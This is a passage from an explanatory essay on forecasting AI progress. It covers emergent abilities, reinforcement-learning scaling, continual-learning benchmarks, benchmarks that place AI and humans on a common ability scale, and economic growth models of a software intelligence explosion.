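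"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers were scored by whether they were entirely right, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong. With many more test questions, even the small models were above chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by using a strict enough scoring rule.

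People worried about safety had read Wei and colleagues as a warning that a larger model might unexpectedly acquire a dangerous skill. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that bigger models do get better, but that there was no evidence of the whole exceeding the sum of its parts. Both views are consistent with claim (a), because both accept that making a model larger, with no change of method, lets it do things a smaller one can't. They disagree about how much warning people will get before a new skill appears.

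The all-or-nothing rule is often the one that matters in practice. A proof with one wrong step isn't a proof, and a long program with one bad line may not run. The same arithmetic applies to any job with many steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

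An AI system that does research in 100 steps and can't correct its own mistakes would go from useless to reliable as its accuracy per step rose from 90 to 99.9 percent. Someone who measured its accuracy at each step would have expected this, but the effect on research would still be abrupt.

### What later work found

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objected that some smooth measures don't capture whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones, which is the purpose of a multiple-choice question. A model can assign a higher probability to the right option without getting any better at distinguishing it from the others. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues concluded that certain abilities appear once a model's loss falls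 below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous scoring.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, best explain why both sides found evidence. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values, then tested them on adding longer numbers than any in their training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that couldn't, with few in between, even when scored on a continuous scale. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model at each size, as nearly everyone does because of the cost, sees a sudden jump at the size where a model first happens to land in the successful group.

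Single-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them, so more of one ingredient, such as width, can't always make up for too little of another, such as depth.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models of 14 to 410 million parameters as they trained. An ability such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared when the network learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, that version could mostly do the task.

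These models are small, and nobody can afford hundreds of training runs at the size of a commercial one. But the results suggest that a company that enlarges its model will probably get new abilities without a new idea, and that it can't use the scaling law to predict which abilities will appear or when. This supports claim (a) fairly well within the range people have tested, but it helps much less in forecasting when human-level AI will arrive.

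### The change of 2024 to 2026

Until 2024 most of the computing power in training went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Progress after GPT-4 was slow on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The highest score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024.

Companies then added a large second stage of training, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning models," beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

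Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress sped up, using four measures:

- the capability index;
- the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which is the length of task (in skilled people's working time) that a model completes half the time;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML, in which a model gets five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools.

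Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. On the first three measures, a single straight line did badly. The best fit overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before the change, which may be too little to reveal one.

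Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so these data don't show whether growth sped up once to a new steady pace or keeps getting faster, as an intelligence explosion would require. Epoch also can't isolate the cause of the speedup, because companies began using more computing power on each answer at about the same time.

Epoch itself warns that the measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where companies focused their training and a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

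### A new method or more of the old one?

One can read reasoning training as an extension of the old method. It starts from a pretrained model and adjusts the same parameters, and its results can be predicted in much the same way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power C increases:

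R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the computing power needed for half the total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Using the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, the researchers closely predicted its scores over the next 50,000.

Others go further and doubt that reinforcement learning adds any ability. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), concluded that it produces no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. The trained model does better when each model gets one try, but the original model often solves more problems when each gets many. On this view, pretraining supplies the abilities, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use the right one.

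The opposite reading is based on evidence that some training choices change a model's ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, much of the common advice on training changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but doing one step of the calculation with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. A company that had kept the old training method and bought more chips would have stayed below 52 percent, and getting past that took a person with an idea. However, larger models also had higher ceilings, which supports the first reading.

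The goal of training has also changed. Models used to be trained mainly to imitate people, which some think slowed their progress within the human range, and are now trained to get answers right. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single scaling law holds for every reinforcement-learning task, so the neat curves for mathematics may not apply to other tasks.

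Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the two readings on mid-sized open models and found some evidence for each. Most often, especially in mathematics, training raised the success rate on a single try but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised the single-try rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent. The trained model used fewer strategies per question on average, yet 12.7 percent of its answers followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original might have used that strategy if given more tries. Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that training can widen the range of solved problems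 just by making rare strategies more common.

Whether training creates a new ability or makes a very rare one more common matters less for forecasting than it seems. A model that would find a certain proof once in ten million attempts can't find it in practice, so training that raises the rate to one in ten effectively gives the model a new ability.

Reasoning training supports claim (a) if improvements to the learning algorithm count as extending a method, as Chalmers held, but not if the recipe has to stay fixed. The slow progress after GPT-4 suggests that the fixed recipe had become an expensive way to advance. Even so, the technique it lacked was an old one that AlphaGo had used by 2016. The change also didn't come at a boundary between grades, since the models of 2024 were already better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

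The faster pace may partly reflect how little computing power reinforcement learning used at first. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only 3.75 percent as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pretraining. A company starting at that level could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much computing power as pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Increases of that size can't continue for long without costing more, so claim (c), that effort keeps up with difficulty, is still open here.

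### Learning after training

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but people keep learning at work for decades. Many skeptics think that giving machines this ability, often called continual learning, is a separate problem that bigger training runs won't solve.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game they are unlikely to have memorized. A model plays the opening part of the game repeatedly, with the rulebook and a directory for its notes, and only the last few playthroughs count. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reports that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human player achieved. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

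The models seldom experimented with different decks of cards, and they kept making the same tactical errors. Even with a written guide containing an expert's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch took the results as evidence that AI is still fairly limited by what its training covers, but allowed that a better setup might bring out more ability.

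That picture was out of date within about three months. Epoch AI reported that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player Epoch had recruited for comparison used the same card. Epoch banned it, but the leading models since Astra's release have still averaged above the median human, according to Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

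A model could score high because it is good at the game from the start. To isolate learning, Epoch compares a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its best score without practice. In July this difference was about zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. The true gains may be larger, because Generality Labs had complained in an outside audit that the way the test manages models' memory handicaps them, and Epoch largely agrees.

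Scores on other tests rose too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, then apply what they learn to harder levels. In March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test, reported that people scored 100 percent and the best AI scored 0.26 percent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only its own written notes, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize doesn't call this human-level AI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

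ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* measures how agents improve over many hours on realistic tasks, including software engineering and scientific problems. Their average performance again follows an S-shaped curve, and learning speed has doubled about every three months across model generations.

These results are evidence against the view that learning from experience needs a breakthrough nobody has made. We can't tell from them whether the gains came from more of the same training or from something the companies added. The tests also cover only hours or days, and the models keep what they learn in notes and working memory while their parameters stay the same. Nobody has shown that notes and working memory can replace what an engineer learns in five years at one firm.

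An intelligence explosion might not depend on AI that learns on the job, though. A company can train its next model on the lessons of the last one's work, while people can't pass on what they learn to their children this way. Each generation of AI systems doing research would learn little as it worked, but its successors would start out knowing what it had found.

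## Whether machines and people fit on one scale

A score at chess or at Earthborne Rangers measures one skill. Anyone who says that AI in general is near the human level, or has passed it, needs a way to combine many such scores, which requires claim (b), that the grades lie on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale but allowed that one number could be a fair summary if abilities rose and fell together. Researchers can check whether abilities do so among AI models and between models and people.

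### How benchmark scores become one number

Models from 2020 all score zero on a test hard enough to separate today's best models, and recent models all get nearly full marks on a test that separated those from 2020. To compare models across years, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. Examiners use a similar technique, item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

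The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise with ability. It is high when a benchmark's questions are similarly hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

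Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They don't determine the size of a unit either, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

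On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, so the scale works like the Elo scale in chess. Ho and colleagues also compared the abilities with METR's time horizons. The fit was close (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and each extra unit of ability went with tasks about 40 times as long. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long each year. The same progress can therefore look steady when plotted as ability but explosive when plotted as time horizon.

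### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's capability index uses the same method with newer data and larger numbers. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These are some of the models that held the record when they came out:

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
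| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11.

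Epoch's trend line gave about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record is at the very top of the expected range. Progress may have sped up again, but one score can't establish that, especially when recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, which is more than two months of progress at the recent rate.

A record on the index may also be hard to notice in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged the model not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The S-shaped curve predicts this, because both models score near 100 percent on easy tasks and differ noticeably only when the difficulty is close to their own level.

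### How well one number describes the machines

Ho and colleagues assumed that a single number could capture a model's ability, while admitting that this is "of course not the case." They wanted to test the simplest version, and it worked fairly well. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The combined number also predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark, for which the median R² was 0.62.

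Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had trained their models for different strengths.

But a good fit doesn't prove that the abilities depend on one another. Height and vocabulary rise together in children aged two to twelve, so one number would predict both quite well, but growing taller doesn't teach children words. The 179 models span several years in which companies used more computing power, more data and better methods, and nearly every ability improved. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and cost.

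The reason the abilities rise together may not matter much for forecasting. If they have risen together for years because companies work on all of them at once, they will probably continue to do so as long as companies keep working that way. The common number is less useful for predicting what a machine trained for one purpose, such as AI research, can do.

### Putting people on the scale

The index compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show where the human level is. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people by treating each group as if it were a model. It takes human scores from published studies and sorts them into tiers. The average-human tier consists mostly of crowd workers. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in a field other than the one being tested, domain experts are specialists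 at about PhD level, and top performers are the best individuals on record. Some scores come from committees.

The formula then gives each tier an expected score on any benchmark. Here are the results for a benchmark of difficulty 2.54, first with an assumed slope of 1 and then with an assumed slope of 3:

| Tier | Ability | Score, slope 1 | Score, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 12% | 0.3% |
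| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 27% | 5% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 50% | 50% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 61% | 78% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 88% | 99.7% |

The lab used a different zero point from Ho and colleagues, so these abilities aren't comparable with the 2.65 for GPT-5 above. On the lab's scale, GPT-5's ability is 2.81, which is between that of a domain expert and that of a committee of domain experts.

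The lab drew a straight line through the best models' abilities over time. The line crosses the level of the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. If extended, it reaches the top performer around October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

If these dates are right, machines will take about five years to get from the level of an average person to that of the best on technical tests, a tenth of the time they took in chess. An expert is exactly as far above an average person as a top performer is above an expert, which is very different from Yudkowsky's diagram. But the dates are evenly spaced because they come from a straight line, so the spacing isn't evidence that progress through the human range was steady.

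The tiers also rest on very little data. Most have two to four scores. The top-performer tier has two, both 90 percent. One came from a top GeoBench player, and the other from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The interval around October 2027 leaves out any uncertainty about where this tier belongs. In mathematics the date already looks too late, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis eleven months before it.

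### Where the single scale breaks

To get these results, the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. The removed benchmarks included ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. These tests are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI models. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

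Part of the cause is missing data. Average people have mostly taken common-sense tests, while specialists have mostly taken hard scientific ones. A benchmark counts as difficult in this system if AI models do badly on it, so crowd workers get a great deal of credit for answering questions that were hard only for AI models. When the lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that educated people would score 100 percent wherever average people scored above 90 percent, most of the expert tiers moved back above the average human.

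Filling the gaps can't resolve a deeper conflict between the human and model scores. Three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test that asks where a ball in a drawing will land. Crowd workers got 34.5 percent on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. Under the formula, anyone who scores above 50 percent on the harder of two tests must also score above 50 percent on the easier one, so MMLU must be harder than VPCT to fit the human scores. But VPCT was harder for models, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups.

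The lab left out the benchmarks on which average humans were furthest ahead of machines. That is reasonable if the question is when machines passed people on technical tests, but it means the lab's claim that machines passed average humans in late 2022 holds only for those tests.

A reader of the study objected that the claims couldn't be true in any ordinary sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and done worse than the leading models, and that it had never claimed the models could replace them. Both points are correct, and more recent evidence shows how much test scores and performance at work can differ. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at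 the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version in which each test-taker has four abilities. The expected score is:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − d)

A₁ to A₄ are the abilities, the weights w are how much each ability counts on the benchmark, and d is the difficulty. The guessing floor, g, is the score a test-taker would get by chance, such as 25 percent on a test with four options per question.

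The researchers didn't choose the four abilities in advance. They let the computer find weights that fitted the scores, and named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

- fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and VPCT);
- scientific knowledge and reasoning (graduate-level science questions and research mathematics);
- agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks such as programming projects and freelance jobs;
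- "legacy QA," a group of older question-answering tests.

Four abilities predicted held-back scores far better than one did. They also let a machine be above an expert at one thing and below at another, which the single scale can't do. The legacy tests are no use for the comparison, because nobody has run them on the newest models. On the other scales the results were as follows, next to the dates from the single scale:

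| Scale | Skilled generalist | Domain expert | Highest tier with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale, technical tests | February 2024 | May 2025 | Top performer, October 2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Passed | Passed | Every tier passed |
| Agentic capabilities | About September 2026 | Between the dates on either side | Committee of domain experts, mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | About September 2026 | Spring 2027 | Top performer, mid-2028 |

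The models' lead in science is less impressive than it sounds. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scored 81 percent and specialists scored 43 percent, but the lab attributes much of that lead to breadth of recall. The lab also estimates that every model since 2023 is above every human tier on this scale, although nobody thinks the models of 2023 were better scientists than people.

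The human lead in fluid intelligence is even less certain. The study has no domain experts' scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the tests that define the scale. Experts rank above generalists on it largely because the researchers built in a rule that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. The rule is plausible for technical subjects, but a chemist may be no better than an accountant at abstract puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that the spring 2027 date for parity with experts could be too late.

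The study needed such assumptions because it had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six scores per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of abilities, and adding the rule about experts didn't fix this. The runs produced the same four abilities only after the researchers added an expectation that each new model in a series, such as the successive versions of Claude Opus, improves on the last.

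Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. The best models were probably above the average human in fluid intelligence in the six majority runs, but below in the other four. On long tasks, the minority runs placed people so much lower that machines would soon pass every tier. The same scores therefore support quite different answers to whether AI has reached the human level, so the dates in the table are closer to illustrations than to forecasts.

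Another limitation of the formula is that it adds abilities together, so a great strength can make up for a weakness. Many jobs don't work that way. An engineer who writes brilliant code but misreads every chart will still cause trouble. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its skills at once, but they could not get a definite answer from their analysis.

### Easy questions and repeated tries

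*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. A much stricter measure is how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent, and the worst of the 18 models reached 19 percent.

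Kelly and colleagues call the difference a reliability gap, but GPT-6.2 Astra is more consistent than that term may suggest. It usually gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. If its errors were random, its 97.8 percent on a single try would give it 16 correct answers in a row only 70 percent of the time, and it does better than that. Most of its remaining failures are on questions it always gets wrong, where asking again doesn't help. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

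People aren't perfectly reliable either. As a check that the questions were easy, four people answered one question from each group without calculators or other tools, and 91 percent of their answers were right. The best models scored higher on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants. If their errors were random, they would get all four variants right only 68 percent of the time, with one try at each. They may well do better, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, but the study can't show that people are more consistent than machines.

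It does give good evidence that people and machines fail at different things. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, mostly because the models misjudged positions or directions or miscounted objects. More reasoning helped far less on visual tasks than on symbolic ones. Raising Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its strict score from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

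Kelly and colleagues also ranked 19 kinds of question by how often people got them right, and again by how often models did. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, so the kinds that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest kinds for models and the easiest for people.

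The researchers may have exaggerated this reversal by including only questions that at least one of five leading models had failed. To write a logic question that a model would get wrong, question writers may have had to make it so intricate that people got it wrong too, while a plain picture of overlapping keys was enough to make a model miscount. The human and machine rankings also come from somewhat different sets of questions. In a random sample of everyday tasks, the correlation would probably be less negative and could be positive.

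The order of difficulty is much more similar from one machine to another than between machines and people, though there are exceptions. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and few failed the other three. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the first eight models tested all failed 461 of the 2,876 items on every try. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was still behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving color.

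### Several human levels

Claim (b) is approximately true of recent AI models. One number predicts most of the variation in their scores, and the highest score on the index has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024. Over the same period, models passed one human tier after another on technical tests. As in chess, progress did not slow at the human level, which counts against the view that each grade is a new problem.

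A single scale doesn't work for both machines and people, because they find different things hard. AI therefore reaches "human-level" on different tasks at different times, over several years, and people's conclusions depend on which of these points they have in mind. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI," a term that at least makes this unevenness explicit.

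Counting mugs probably has little to do with AI research, so a forecast based on an average over all human skills could put the start of an intelligence explosion too late. A forecast based on science exams could put it too early, since the models that beat experts on them still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. The agentic scale is the closest of the four to research work, but its human tiers also moved the most between runs.

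Whether a fast takeoff has already failed to happen can depend on which crossing of human level one counts from. Someone who counts from May 2025, when models passed experts on technical tests, can point out that more than eighteen months have passed without superintelligence. Someone who counts from when AI matches a committee of experts at long tasks, perhaps in mid-2027, would answer that the takeoff hasn't begun.

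## Growth models of self-improving AI

Economists who model an intelligence explosion usually don't need to place machines and people on one scale, because they assume that AI can already do AI research about as well as a person. They then work out whether progress would speed up or fade. Their models are therefore mostly about claim (c), that the effort needed for each step doesn't outgrow the ability to supply it.

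Most of these models track efficiency. If researchers find a way to run an AI system on half the computing power without reducing its ability, its efficiency has doubled, and a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. If those copies do AI research, the next improvement may come sooner.

### The growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

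dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology (in this case, efficiency), dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant. The other two symbols stand for obstacles:

- λ measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so λ is at most 1. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress.
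- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24 percent unless labor increases.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth gradually slows. If AI does the research, however, labor equals the computing power spent on running AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Putting L = CA into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

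New chips and factories take years to build, so the models hold C constant. The equation then becomes dA/dt = k × A^p, where k is a constant and p = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement adds labor, which speeds up research, but also uses up an easy idea, which slows it down. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and the growth rate keeps rising.

Ord writes r for the exponent p, but in much of the literature r is the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. Growth changes from fading to accelerating when either quantity passes 1, but their values otherwise differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. From here on, r means the ratio.

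Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 0.693 a year, which would double it every year if the rate never changed:

| p | A after five years | Time for each doubling | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 14 | 15% longer than the one before | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 32 | Always one year | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | About 370 | 13% shorter than the one before | Vertical asymptote at 7.2 years |

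A vertical asymptote is a date at which the equation makes A infinite. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then, perhaps after an enormous increase in A. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

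The exponent also does not determine how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. A leading company employs thousands of researchers, but its computers might run the equivalent of millions. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as much labor immediately makes research about 63 times faster, whatever β is. Forethought therefore treats this initial jump separately from any later acceleration. Showing that p is below 1 rules out a runaway process, but AI could still make several years of progress in a few months.

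### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate r from history. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If that rate stays roughly constant for years while labor grows, the extra labor must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. So λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, and

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, for example, r is 1.

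*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, with central values from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). An earlier analysis of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues gave 0.83.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's central values for r to calculate how quickly AI progress would accelerate. If AI did all the research, r stayed at these values and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

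Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about their own numbers, and argue that the whole debate depends on less reliable data than most people realize. Counts of published papers leave out ideas that researchers borrow from other fields, and counts of a company's staff and chips leave out research done elsewhere. They think we would now learn more from experiments than from another analysis of the same history.

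The growth rate of efficiency is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the training process they cover. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest 2.1. The paper itself uses a tripling of efficiency, which puts r exactly on the border.

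So the historical record makes an r above 1 quite plausible but can't establish it. The record also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research and computing power grew rapidly, whereas the models apply r to a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

### Whether computing power would run short

Jones's equation has only one input, labor, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

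How much a shortage of computing power would limit AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing power and labor. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for the shortage, for example by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is below 1, limited computing power caps research output however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

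To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so the change in how much the companies bought per employee shows how readily they substituted it for labor. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

They then tried a second version. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models may be what matters. These experiments grow more expensive as the models grow. With this version, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

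The second result is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had little information about research computing and set it at one-third of training computing for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the data can't show how companies behave when it does. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, though nobody knows how far that will work as models grow.

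A ceiling could also be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That rules out a runaway process, but a year's progress would still take only 12 days. But the ceiling falls quickly as σ falls. If labor and computing power count equally, a σ of 0.5 limits research output to twice its present level.

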